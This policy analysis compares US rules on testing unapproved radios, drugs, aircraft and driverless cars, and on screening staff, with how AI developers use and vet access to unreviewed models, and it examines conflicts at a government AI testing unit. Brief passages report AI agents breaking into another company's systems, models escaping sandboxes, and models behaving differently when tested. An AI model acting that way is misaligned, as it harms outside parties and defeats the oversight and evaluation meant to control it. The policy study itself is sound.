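Some prototypes can leave the building without such a licence. A company designing a wireless router can test it elsewhere to see how well it performs and whether customers would accept it. The router must follow the FCC's technical rules and carry a label warning that it lacks authorisation, and the company must take it back or disable it afterwards. These conditions are the same whoever operates the device. For one kind of amplifier, a company may build no more than ten for evaluation while it prepares its application.

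The main dispute has been about sales. *New FCC Equipment Marketing Rules Allow Pre Sale of Radio Frequency Devices*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports the industry's complaint that the old ban on marketing was onerous and stifled innovation. The FCC relaxed the ban in 2021. Companies can now advertise an unauthorised device to the public and sign conditional sales contracts, but they can't deliver it to consumers until it is authorised. They must keep a record of each sale and its buyer for five years, and recover any devices already sent to shops if certification fails.

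The sales ban does not cover equipment made solely for export or equipment for the federal government's own use. By contrast, the June order against Anthropic restricted foreign users.

### Drugs and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) treats nearly every use of an unapproved drug in people as research. eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application* counts any use of a drug as an experiment, except the use of a marketed drug in medical practice. The company must set out its plan in an application to the FDA, which must be in effect before a trial starts. The first trials typically involve 20 to 80 people, and the last ones several hundred to several thousand.

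A company's own employees can run the trial. They can apparently be subjects too, since the definition of a subject does not exclude them. The worry is that employees may feel pressured to take part because they think refusing would harm their careers. The international guideline on good clinical practice, ICH E6, has long listed drug company employees among the people who may not feel free to refuse. The usual protections are informed consent and review by an ethics board.

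Until the FDA approves a drug, the company can't promote it as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test the market for it. The company can charge for the drug only with the FDA's written permission, and then only for the direct costs of supplying it. To charge in a trial, it must also show that the drug is so expensive to provide that it couldn't run the trial otherwise. Some patients can get an unapproved drug for treatment outside a trial, with similar limits on price.

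The rules for medical devices, in eCFR's *Investigational Device Exemptions*, are a little less strict. The price of an experimental device may cover research and development as well as manufacturing and handling. An application must list the investigators and certify that each has signed an agreement to follow the rules.

A drug company also can't unduly prolong a trial once it seems to have enough data to apply for approval. Otherwise, a company that could charge freely for an experimental drug might prefer to stay in the testing stage, where it has not yet had to prove that the drug works.

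Enforcement against promoting drugs before approval seems rare. Eye on FDA, a blog about drug regulation, reviewed the agency's past citations and found that those for promoting investigational drugs were uncommon. Companies may be obeying the rule, or the FDA may seldom enforce it.

### Experimental aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets a manufacturer fly an unapproved aircraft under an experimental certificate. eCFR's *Issue of experimental airworthiness certificates* lists the permitted purposes, which include research, showing that the aircraft meets the regulations, and training the applicant's own crews. A manufacturer applying to run an experiment must state its purpose, the area, and the estimated time or number of flights.

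The operating rules in the eCFR require test flights to take place over open water or sparsely populated areas with light air traffic. The aircraft must stay in an area assigned by the FAA until the operator has shown that it is controllable at all its normal speeds and has no hazardous features. It normally flies only by day and in weather clear enough for the pilot to navigate by sight. The operator must tell everyone on board that the aircraft is experimental, and the FAA can limit who may be on board. Midwest Flyer's *Understanding Experimental Aircraft Limitations* adds that the FAA issues limits specific to each purpose, and that these form part of the certificate.

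A manufacturer can show an aircraft to possible buyers before it is approved, usually once it has flown for 50 hours, according to eCFR's *Experimental airworthiness certificates*. The manufacturer can't run an airline service with the unapproved aircraft.

Operators have disputed what counts as commercial use. Warbird Adventures, a Florida company, sold flying lessons in a Second World War fighter that had a limited certificate, which is related to the experimental certificate and has a similar ban on carrying people for hire. The company argued that a lesson was not carriage for hire. In 2021 a federal appeals court sided with the FAA, which then told owners of experimental aircraft that they needed its permission for some paid lessons, even in their own planes. Congress and the FAA later relaxed the rule, but settling how to treat paid lessons took several years.

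The FAA also issues special flight permits for aircraft that do not meet its requirements but can still fly safely. The purposes listed in the eCFR include flying to a repair base, testing newly built aircraft and moving aircraft away from danger. The applicant must state the route, the crew required and every requirement the aircraft does not meet.

### Driverless cars in California

Of the four sets of rules, only California's clearly give the maker's staff special status. A 2012 state law allows only the manufacturer's employees, contractors and other people the manufacturer designates to operate a driverless car during testing.

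The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) moves each company through three stages: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment (Fredly, 2026, *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles*). Under rules approved in April 2026, a company must complete 50,000 test miles at each testing stage for ordinary vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones. It must also submit a safety case, a structured argument that the vehicle and the company's operations are safe.

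The same rules expand collision reporting and require companies to report how far their vehicles travel. If public safety requires it, the DMV can limit the size of a company's fleet and where, how fast and in what weather it drives, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

Robotaxi companies also need permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, and the new DMV rules leave those requirements unchanged, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech. When the commission opened its pilot programme in 2018, companies could carry passengers but not charge them. Waymo gave driverless rides to its own employees in San Francisco from March 2022, and in August 2023 the commission allowed it to charge the public there.

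In December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving cars without a testing permit. It argued that it did not need one because a person in the driver's seat supervised each car. California's DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars within about a week, and Uber moved the programme to Arizona. One of its test cars killed a pedestrian there in March 2018, with a safety driver at the wheel.

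### Does the maker test while the customer waits?

The rules mostly fit this pattern, although companies can do a surprising amount of business before approval. A company that makes radio equipment, such as routers, can take orders, an aircraft manufacturer can give demonstrations, and a drug company can sometimes recover its costs. But until the product is approved, ordinary customers can't receive the router and airlines can't carry passengers on the aircraft.

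These rules generally let a maker test an unapproved product but not use it for ordinary work. A manufacturer can't use an aircraft certified for research to carry spare parts between its factories, because the certificate doesn't cover that purpose. A drug company can't stock its staff clinic with its own unapproved painkiller. By this standard, a developer goes beyond testing when its engineers use an unreviewed model to write code for its products.

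Driverless cars are a partial exception. When a Waymo employee took a driverless car to a meeting, the ride was both useful transport for the employee and a test for Waymo. This is much closer to how AI developers use their own models.

### Why the comparison is harder for AI

In these industries, regulators can often tell commercial use from testing by tracking where the product goes or who pays for it. Internal deployment of a model involves neither delivery nor payment. When an engineer asks a new model to repair the company's billing system, for example, nobody buys anything and the model stays on the company's servers. But the company gets working code, and if someone monitors the session, it also learns something about the model's faults.

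While a model is under review, a government could let engineers try it on real tasks but bar them from merging its code into products or using it to build the next model. An inspector could check much of this from the history of the codebase. This rule may work better than banning all useful work, which would make the tests unrealistic, or allowing any work that teaches the company something, which would ban almost nothing. However, some faults appear only after code has been running for weeks, and the developer would not find those during the review.

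A second difficulty is that model weights can be copied. An aircraft is one object with a serial number, and a radio company can collect its prototypes at the end of a trial, but a developer that deletes one copy of its weights hasn't proved that the others are gone. A limit of ten copies, like the one for amplifiers, would reduce the number of places to steal the weights from but would barely limit use, because a developer can run thousands of agents from one copy. The developer would need to record who can access each copy and what each agent is doing.

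An unapproved AI model can also harm people outside the company, which makes drug trials a poor guide, because their main safeguard is the consent of the person who takes the drug. In July, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems without its consent. The other three industries routinely deal with danger to outsiders. Radio companies contain the signal, aircraft manufacturers test their planes away from people, and driverless car companies start with a safety driver, though the death in Arizona shows that supervision can fail.

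The radio rules are close to the best guide, since a Faraday cage is a lot like a sandbox. But a well-built cage blocks a signal however sophisticated the transmitter is, whereas a sandbox is software, and models have already found ways out of several. The radio rules also offer little guidance on a device that works safely in the cage but has to do something useful outside it before anyone knows whether it is ready.

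Despite the differences between aircraft and AI models, the aircraft rules are the best fit for AI. They are designed for tests that can kill people who have nothing to do with them, and they limit each permission to a purpose, an area and sometimes a crew. They also allow a faulty aircraft to be moved for repair. They don't solve the copying problem, so a rule for AI would need record-keeping requirements from another industry.

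### A "testing and repair only" rule

One of the five forms of staff restriction compared earlier limits use to testing and repair. The table shows how a government could base such a rule on experimental certificates and special flight permits.

| Rule for aircraft | Possible rule for a model |
|---|---|
| The applicant states the purpose and the expected time or number of flights | The developer lists the tests and repairs it plans, with an end date and a limit on agent runs |
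| The aircraft stays in an assigned area until the operator shows that it is controllable | The model runs only in isolated environments until tests show that it keeps to its instructions |
| The applicant lists the crew that the flight requires | The developer lists the jobs that require access, such as testing, repair, safety research and guarding the weights |
| The applicant states every way in which the aircraft falls short | The developer discloses the jailbreaks and misbehaviour it knows about |
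| Nobody flies the aircraft for another purpose | Nobody merges the model's code into products, sells its output or uses it to build a successor |

Two additional rules from other industries would help. Like a radio company, the developer would keep records for several years, covering each copy of the weights and everyone with access. Like a drug company, it could not prolong testing once it had enough evidence to seek wider use. The government would also need a deadline for its review, because a slow one would keep a finished model from the developer's staff and customers.

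The developer should not have to apply again for every repair. The FAA can give airlines with an approved programme a continuing permit to fly faulty aircraft to a maintenance base. A developer with good monitoring could have a similar permit, so that an engineer who finds a jailbreak could start work on it immediately.

If a rule like this had applied in June, Anthropic's engineers could have kept working on the new classifier for Fable 5, whatever their nationality. The marketing department and the agents that write ordinary product code would have gone back to Opus 4.8. By the rough estimate in the earlier worked example, 30 days under the rule would have lost the company about 8 per cent of its working time.

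The hardest part to copy is the proof that the aircraft is controllable. A test pilot can fly it through each manoeuvre and report what happened, whereas some AI models behave differently when they are being tested. A government would therefore have less reason to trust a model's good result, and might have to let the model out of its isolated environment in small steps, with close monitoring at each one.

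Breaches would also be harder to notice than an experimental aircraft flying over a city, because nobody outside the developer can see what an engineer types into a model. Someone independent would have to sample the logs and the code history. Aviation offers no easy way to arrange such independent checks, because the FAA leaves much of the certification work to manufacturers' own employees.

A government that followed the aircraft rules closely would limit how a developer's staff could use a new model from its first internal run, before any review began. An aircraft manufacturer needs its certificate before the first flight, and can do more with the aircraft as evidence builds up. If a successful review lifted the limits on the model, the developer would want the review to happen early. Limits that began only with the review would give the developer a reason to delay it, because staff could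 do less with the model once it started. The United States would need a new law to impose limits from the first internal run.

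## How do other industries screen the employees who handle a dangerous technology?

US rules on dangerous pathogens require an FBI check on everyone who handles them, including citizens. Nuclear and semiconductor rules depend mostly on a worker's citizenship, and encryption rules exempt nearly all of a US company's foreign staff. For AI, the federal government has so far only offered to help developers vet their employees.

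### Dangerous pathogens

"Select agents" are the germs and toxins that US regulators consider most dangerous to people, animals or crops, such as anthrax and ricin. Anyone who wants access to them, from a professor to a lab technician, first needs a security risk assessment. The FBI searches electronic records for anything that makes the applicant a "restricted person" under federal law. Grounds include a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, illegal drug use and unlawful presence in the country. The law also bars citizens of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, such as Iran, unless they have a green card. Nationality doesn't disqualify citizens of other countries, such as France or China, who are on work visas.

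The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture jointly run the Federal Select Agent Program, which grants or refuses access to dangerous pathogens and toxins. An approval lasts three years, and 8,902 people held one at the end of 2024. That year the programme granted 4,210 approvals, including renewals, and turned down 18 people. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions and three used illegal drugs. Four people appealed, and all lost. The FBI had a backlog of thousands of checks in 2003, but by the end of 2004 it usually finished one within 45 days. No more recent figure is known.

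The programme therefore refuses about four applicants in a thousand, and in 2024 it refused nobody for links to terrorism or a foreign state. Such people may be very rare, or the check may deter them from applying. It may also miss some, since records can't show what someone intends to do. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, an American who had spent years working on anthrax vaccines for the army. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous agents must now also assess each person's suitability themselves and keep watching for warning signs.

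The programme reports that since 2003 no laboratory worker has died, and no member of the public has fallen ill, because of work in a regulated laboratory. That is mostly evidence of safe handling. The 14 security matters that the programme referred to the FBI in 2024 are more relevant to screening. Nine involved lost material. One laboratory later found its material, and the other eight attributed their losses to poor records. None of the descriptions mentions a theft.

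The rules on select agents seem to have made research more expensive. In a 2010 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Dias and colleagues compared papers on anthrax and Ebola from before and after Congress tightened the law in 2001 and 2002. More scientists entered the field, but each million dollars of US funding produced only between a fifth and a half as many papers as before. Screening probably explains little of this drop, because the same laws also required locks, inventories and inspections, and the government was putting a lot of new money into the field.

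### Nuclear technology

Classified nuclear work requires a security clearance, which the Department of Energy normally gives only to US citizens. Investigators look into an applicant's finances, foreign contacts, drug use and past conduct, and officials then weigh the whole record. The highest clearances often take more than six months. Rejected applicants can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge and then appeal. Since 2025, federal law has barred Chinese and Russian citizens, among others, from the non-public parts of the nuclear weapons laboratories unless the department grants a waiver.

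Security clearance checks don't catch everyone. Jonathan Toebbe, a US Navy engineer with a high clearance, tried to sell submarine reactor designs to a foreign country and handed over some of them. In 2022, a judge sentenced him to more than 19 years in prison.

Separate rules, known as Part 810, cover unclassified know-how such as the design of civilian power reactors. A US company can share it with an employee from a listed country, such as France or Japan, without asking for permission. For a Chinese or Indian employee, the company generally needs a specific authorisation from the Secretary of Energy, who must get the State Department's agreement and consult other agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2014 that the Department of Energy often missed its own targets for parts of this process.

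An exception applies at licensed nuclear facilities such as power stations. A foreign employee of a US company can work with the technology there if she passes the site's background and psychological checks and signs a confidentiality agreement, and if her employer reports the arrangement to the department. She is screened as an individual rather than by country, but only where a licensed site already has a system for doing so.

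It is hard to say how much Part 810 improves security or hinders research, because there appears to be no regular public count of employees refused under it. The defendant in the best-known prosecution under these rules, Szuhsiung Ho, was a naturalised American who had recruited US experts for a Chinese state nuclear company. Part 810 applied to him because it restricts not only foreign staff but also Americans who help foreign nuclear programmes.

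### Semiconductors

A chip company needs a deemed-export licence before it shows certain controlled technology to a foreign engineer. According to Just Security, each application covers one person, and officials study her résumé for signs that she might pass the technology on. BIS decides, and the Defense, Energy and State departments can review the case. The company has to keep her away from the controlled work until the licence arrives. If BIS intends to refuse, the company can respond before the decision and later appeal to a senior Commerce Department official.

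In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) handled 25 deemed-export applications for British nationals, approving 24 and returning the other without a decision. BIS put these at 1.7 per cent of the world total, which implies about 1,500 applications for all nationalities and industries. No count of refusals for Chinese employees is known. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that BIS denied at most about 2 per cent of licences by value for software and technology exports to China in general in 2020. However, CSET warns that companies seldom pay for a long application when they expect a refusal, so the low rate doesn't show that the system is lenient.

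The published waiting times cover export licences of every kind. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gave an average of 38 days in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2023* and 62 days for 2025 in its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. BIS points out that 62 days is well within the legal benchmark of 90, and that a 43-day government shutdown slowed its work. Cases involving China take longer, averaging about 90 days in 2022 compared with 43 for the rest, according to testimony summarised in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Enforcement of China Export Restrictions a Top Priority, Senate Hears*.

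Companies complain about the delays. In the US-China Business Council's industry survey, *Stagnated US export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (2026), 56 per cent of companies said that licences like their pending ones had taken one to three months before the current administration. Only 30 per cent believed that BIS followed its own procedures and timelines to a great or moderate extent. The council represents American companies that do business in China and want faster licences, so its survey may overstate the delays, but BIS's own averages support the claim that licensing has slowed.

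When the United States restricted exports of technology for the most advanced chips to China in October 2022, it still let employers in the United States share the technology and source code with Chinese nationals there without a licence. BIS had consulted the National Security Council and cleared the exemption with three other departments. Officials concluded that the talent's value to national security outweighed the risk that some of these engineers would send technology home. When BIS asked for public comments a year later, most supported the exemption, warning that a licence requirement would hurt recruitment, force out experienced engineers and disrupt planning.

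The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *BIS’ Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats* (2024) objected to how little BIS did about the risk that remained under the exemption, though it did not oppose the exemption itself. BIS relied on companies to vet their engineers and limit access, and it had no programme to check whether they did this well. BIS at first declined to write a plan to reduce the risk, but in August 2024 it accepted the inspector general's recommendation to take action and promised more outreach to companies. The audit doesn't report any leak by an exempted engineer, but BIS might not have heard of one because it never inspected the companies' controls.

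The exemption is not known to have been repealed. If it was still in force in June 2026, a Chinese engineer in California could study the design of an advanced AI chip without a licence, while a French engineer at Anthropic needed a licence to use Fable 5.

### Encryption

For much of the 1990s, the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could need a licence before letting a foreign programmer work on it. The government dropped this requirement for most foreign staff in 2000. Under a standing permission called License Exception ENC, a US company can now share encryption technology and source code with its foreign employees, contractors and interns for internal use, including developing new products. The company doesn't have to apply or wait for a review. Nationals of a few embargoed countries, such as Iran, don't qualify. The finished product may still need a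 government review before the company exports it.

Since nobody applies, there are no refusals to count or appeal, and companies lose almost no research because of the rule. The rule also does very little to catch a disloyal programmer. The government could accept this weakness because strong encryption was already widely available abroad, so keeping it from a foreign employee in California protected very little.

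This reasoning applies to only part of an AI developer's work. An employee who prompts a model already on sale has much the same access as a paying customer, so a blanket exception for her seems safe. The reasoning does not cover an employee with access to the weights of an unreleased model, because nobody outside the company has those weights.

### One engineer under four systems

Suppose an engineer named Lin is a Chinese citizen with a clean record and a temporary US work visa. Four American companies want to hire her. The table shows what each would have to do, and what would change if she later got a green card.

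| Field | Lin on a work visa | Lin with a green card |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | The FBI checks her records, and she probably gets access | The same check |
| Nuclear, classified | She can't normally get a clearance | The same, until she becomes a citizen |
| Nuclear, unclassified | A power station can admit her after its own checks; a reactor design firm needs an authorisation from the Secretary of Energy | No authorisation for her nationality; the site's own checks still apply |
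| Semiconductors | No licence for the most advanced chip technology, if the 2022 exemption still applies; a licence for some older technology | No licence |
| Encryption | She can start at once | She can start at once |

Lin is equally trustworthy in every row, but the answers range from access on her first day to no access. Several would change if she got a green card, even though that would reveal nothing new about her.

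Screening by country is quick for people from friendly countries and slow for everyone else. It treats Lin the same as a Chinese engineer with secret ties to the army, at least until someone reads their résumés. It also doesn't cover American insiders like Toebbe.

Individual screening handles Lin's case better, and the pathogen rules show that a government can screen thousands of people and refuse few of them, though such a quick check is shallow. A nuclear clearance is much more thorough, but if a developer had to wait more than six months for each new researcher to be cleared, it might release a new model before the researcher could work on the current one.

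A blanket exception avoids these delays but relies completely on the employer. That may be reasonable if someone inspects the employer's controls, but BIS was not doing this for advanced chips when the inspector general checked.

Ordinary licensing probably could not have coped with the June order against Anthropic. If the order covered 900 employees, as the earlier worked example assumed, and each needed one application, Anthropic alone would have added 900 cases to a system that handled about 1,500 in 2022. A licence that took the average 62 days would have arrived about six weeks after Lutnick withdrew the order.

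### What is proposed for AI staff

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gives defence, energy and intelligence agencies 120 days to form security partnerships with willing companies. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with joint attack exercises, shared threat intelligence and better security for data centres. Developers can therefore decline help with vetting, and agencies don't have to offer it.

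The memorandum doesn't specify whom to vet, what should disqualify someone or whether a rejected employee can appeal. The 120 days ended in early October. As of early December, no agency is publicly known to have vetted a developer's staff under the memorandum, but the vetting could well be confidential, so it may have begun.

Just Security offers a much more detailed proposal. Each developer would write a technology control plan, which sets out who can access controlled technology and on what conditions. Chip makers, defence contractors and universities have used such plans for decades. BIS expects a plan to cover physical and computer security, screening, training, the company's checks on itself and the commitment of its managers.

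Under the plan, a developer would match the depth of vetting to the harm that an employee could do.

- Most staff would get a check of their immigration status and a search for their names on government lists.
- People who use unreleased models, or test models for help with weapons or cyberattacks, would also answer questions about their foreign contacts.
- The few who can move raw weights or switch off safeguards would go through something close to a clearance, with a detailed questionnaire, a look at their finances and continuing checks.

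Lin could therefore work on most projects after a simple check. Some jobs would still require a licence, and Just Security points out that the export exceptions for citizens of partner countries leave out China. Commerce can write a broader exception, as it did for encryption.

California law makes it harder to screen employees. Employers there who hire an outside firm to investigate someone's background must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get their written consent and let them request a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate shouldn't see a counterintelligence assessment. Just Security suggests that the government keep the sensitive information and send the developer only a recommendation. Alternatively,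 Congress could override parts of the state law for a small set of sensitive AI jobs.

Under the first option, Lin could lose her project because of an error in her government file and never learn why. Her employer couldn't correct the error because it wouldn't have seen the file either. A biologist flagged by the FBI can appeal, and a nuclear worker can get a hearing. Just Security doesn't propose an equivalent for AI staff, but a fair system would need one.

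### Is vetting too weak or too costly?

Some people think company vetting falls far short of what the threat requires. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that protecting the most advanced models from foreign states would eventually take extreme vetting, security clearances, constant monitoring and much less freedom for staff. If he is right about the threat, a questionnaire for employees with access to the model weights is only a small part of the security needed.

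At least one insider is known to have stolen AI technology. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a Chinese national and former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied files about Google's AI chips and supercomputers while secretly working with companies in China. He formed those ties after Google hired him, so even a very thorough check before hiring would have missed them. Continuing checks, as in the top tier of the Just Security plan, would have been more likely to find them, but only if Google had considered his job sensitive enough to require them.

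Critics worried about the downsides of vetting can cite the government's own reasoning on advanced chips, where four departments accepted some risk of leaks because they thought losing foreign engineers would do more harm. The same could easily be true of AI, since its developers also depend heavily on foreign researchers. Graded vetting would limit this harm by leaving most staff alone, but nobody has published an estimate of what it would cost a developer or how many people it would turn away.

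Companies also run a legal risk if they screen workers too strictly. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export checks that put unnecessary demands on non-citizen workers. A developer that reacts to the June order by hiring fewer foreigners could face similar claims. Clear government rules on which AI jobs need vetting would reduce that risk, but the memorandum doesn't require any agency to write them.

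## What conflicts of interest arise when the government body that tests models also controls access to them?

A government body that controls access to a model has a stake in what its testers find, because the results may show that it restricted the model for a poor reason or released it too early. The US government also uses frontier models, promotes the companies that make them and has fought one of those companies in court. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result to suit these interests, but the main testing unit stopped publishing its results in June 2026, so outsiders have little to check.

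### One department restricted the models and tested the repair

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick oversaw both the testing and the access restrictions in the June case, because CAISI and BIS both belong to his department. CAISI tested Anthropic's repaired safeguards before he withdrew the last restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

It is unclear how much CAISI's tests influenced that decision. In his announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick cited BIS's "evaluation of the diversion risks", meaning the risk that the models would reach someone who should not have them. But BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, later told Congress that such assessments were CAISI's job, S&P Global reported.

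The only public account of CAISI's verdict comes from Anthropic, which wrote that CAISI researchers had tested "both our prior and new safeguards" and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is accurate, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had led Lutnick to act. This seems to conflict with what a US official told Axios, that CAISI and the NSA had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate. Both accounts could be true, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still let through the one technique that officials wanted blocked. The law firm Spencer Fane describes CAISI's test as independent confirmation, but the firm is summarising Anthropic's announcement.

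### What could have biased the test?

CAISI had some reasons to be harsh. Its boss had taken two products off the market over a jailbreak, and a finding that the jailbreak was trivial would have made him look reckless. Some officials were also angry with Anthropic. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), administration officials complain that the company failed to "honor" the June executive order, although that order is voluntary. A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that the dispute might come down to an "attitude fix", after which everyone in government would feel "safe, secure and happy". CAISI can't test a company's attitude, so if this was a real condition for lifting the restriction, the technical result mattered less than it seemed to.

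By late June, the testers also faced pressure to be lenient. Lutnick was negotiating the models' return, and a bad result would have prolonged a dispute that was hurting American customers. The government may also have had an earlier judgement to defend. Anthropic wrote that it had worked with the US government to attack Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, and Axios reports the company's claim that the government explicitly approved the release, though another source close to Anthropic claimed only that officials had raised no objection. Anthropic did not name the agency that did the earlier tests. If it was CAISI, any serious flaw in the old safeguards would have been one it had missed.

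CAISI's reported praise for the old safeguards undercut Lutnick's reason for acting, which is mild evidence that the testers felt free to disagree with him. But the praise may also have protected their own earlier work. The company that reported it had the most to gain from it, and CAISI has published no methods or results.

In September, Lutnick told an interviewer that the administration trusted Anthropic, explaining, "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side", according to Axios' *Lutnick* (2026). He was answering a question about Anthropic's chief executive, not about safeguards, but he made trust sound like a reward for cooperating.

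### What else does the government want from the models?

The agencies that protect the country's computers also want to use these models. The NSA breaks into foreign networks as well as defending American ones, so a model that finds unknown security flaws is valuable to it. Its director also decides which models the June order covers. This gives the agency a reason to rate a model as dangerous, because the government may then get it early and others may get it later.

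A delay can also serve the public by giving federal agencies time to harden their systems, as one official wanted in June. But the length of a review would then depend on how fast those agencies install patches, which the developer can't control. There is no publicly known case of the NSA delaying a model to keep the advantage for itself.

The Pentagon also had a dispute with Anthropic, which it had labeled a supply chain risk. A federal judge called that decision "Orwellian". In May, Tom's Hardware reported that the administration planned to phase out government use of Anthropic's tools over six months and that two lawsuits were unresolved. Frenkel and Swanson also mentioned Anthropic's suit over the label when they wrote about the end of the June restrictions.

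The NSA, which helped judge Anthropic's repairs in June, is part of the Defense Department, and Anthropic was fighting one of that department's decisions in court at the time. A White House official told Axios that the Pentagon dispute was completely unrelated to the export controls, and nobody has shown that it affected the tests. Still, a judge may not hear a case in which her employer is a party, even if she is sure she can be fair.

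Other parts of the government mainly want the industry to grow. The government's website *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* says the country is in a race and intends to win it. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that within days of restricting Anthropic, Lutnick led meetings on the sidelines of the G7 summit about expanding access to advanced models. David Sacks, the White House adviser, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, no matter who ran the tests.

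The aim of beating China can lead officials either to release a model or to hold it back. An official who worries most about losing the market will want American models released quickly, while one who worries about Chinese spying or copying will want to hold them back. Officials can cite "national security" for either decision, so it is hard to tell from the stated reason whether a test result drove it.

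The officials who hold these interests don't always get on. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent does not oversee AI testing, yet Amazon took its concerns about Fable 5 to him. Axios reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross had not acted urgently enough. One source called Bessent "the more reasonable actor" compared with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who has openly disdained Anthropic. When no official is clearly responsible for a decision, a well-connected company can take its case, or its complaint about a rival, to whichever official is most likely to agree.

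### CAISI in 2026

CAISI lost two directors in about three months. In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher. He moved across the country and gave up his Anthropic shares, but lost the post after four days. MeriTalk relays a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, cites a Commerce official who thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

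Officials had some reason to worry about Burns, since a former employee may favour old colleagues even after selling his shares. But CAISI could have kept him away from tests of Anthropic's models and let him run the rest. The White House instead removed him altogether during a feud with the company. That gives later directors a reason to be harsh on Anthropic, since they would know that seeming friendly to it could get them removed too.

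The next director, Chris Fall, ran the technical meetings with Anthropic in June and resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director, and CAISI still had no permanent director in November.

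CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in the week after President Trump signed the June order, but it kept testing models internally. Cairncross and other officials had told it to stop publishing while the government implemented the order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story carried by Hindustan Times. The White House had already told CAISI in May to take down the announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

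The halt seems to have been partly a dispute over which part of government should do the work. The Journal reported that some officials were upset because they thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI was already doing. The national security memorandum of the same period mentions security officials in its section on AI threats but leaves out CAISI. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, also describes reports that officials wanted the traditional security agencies to take charge.

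CAISI did not resume publishing research when the White House finished its testing framework in August. A short pause while the new rules took shape would have been reasonable, but members of Congress began asking that month why it had continued. In November, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI was still publishing no research.

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart. According to S&P Global, BIS has $122 million for enforcement and has asked Congress for $301 million. The Commerce Department spends about twelve times as much on enforcing export controls as on finding out which models might need them, though the comparison is rough because BIS polices all exports, from chips to aircraft parts.

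The autumn change from CAISI to CAISSI added "Advancing Innovation" to the centre's full name. Lutnick had already presented the 2025 name change as a move away from regulation "used under the guise of national security". Staff will probably take the new name as a sign that they should help the industry as well as test its products.

The White House also took more direct control of the staff. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cites a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move there and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy. A senior Commerce official said that Lutnick had invited both men as early as April to manage the centre jointly with him. The report is consistent with what two former officials told the Associated Press about informal reporting to the White House,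 but both accounts rely on unnamed sources.

The new arrangement doesn't separate testing from control over access. The testers used to work for the official who restricted Anthropic's models, and some of them now also answer to Cairncross and Kratsios, whose offices reportedly asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6.

### The case for being close to the White House

A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to decision-makers. The Associated Press reports that others argue being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

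The June case gives this argument some support. Lutnick restricted two models within about a day of Amazon's conversation with Bessent. If CAISI's testers had been involved in the decision, they could have explained how serious the jailbreak was before he signed the letter. Senior officials can easily overlook good work from a small unit without a permanent director.

Critics fear that officials could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and sidelines consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. None of the critics quoted, including Toh, identifies a finding that anyone has changed.

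Officials could have testers nearby and still let outsiders check their work. The Associated Press compares CAISSI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which both crash-tests cars and writes the safety standards, but publishes its data so that a carmaker or a university can check it and object. CAISSI could publish at least its verdict, its general method and the date of its conclusion, while keeping attack techniques and classified details secret. This would make it much harder for an official to change a result quietly.

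### Dependence on the developers

CAISSI also depends on the companies it tests, because its agreements with them are voluntary. A developer that disliked the results could in principle stop sharing models. After June that would be risky, since Kessler has made clear that BIS can restrict a model if its developer does not cooperate. This threat can get the testers a model, but it is less useful for getting the developer's best engineers to explain how the model works.

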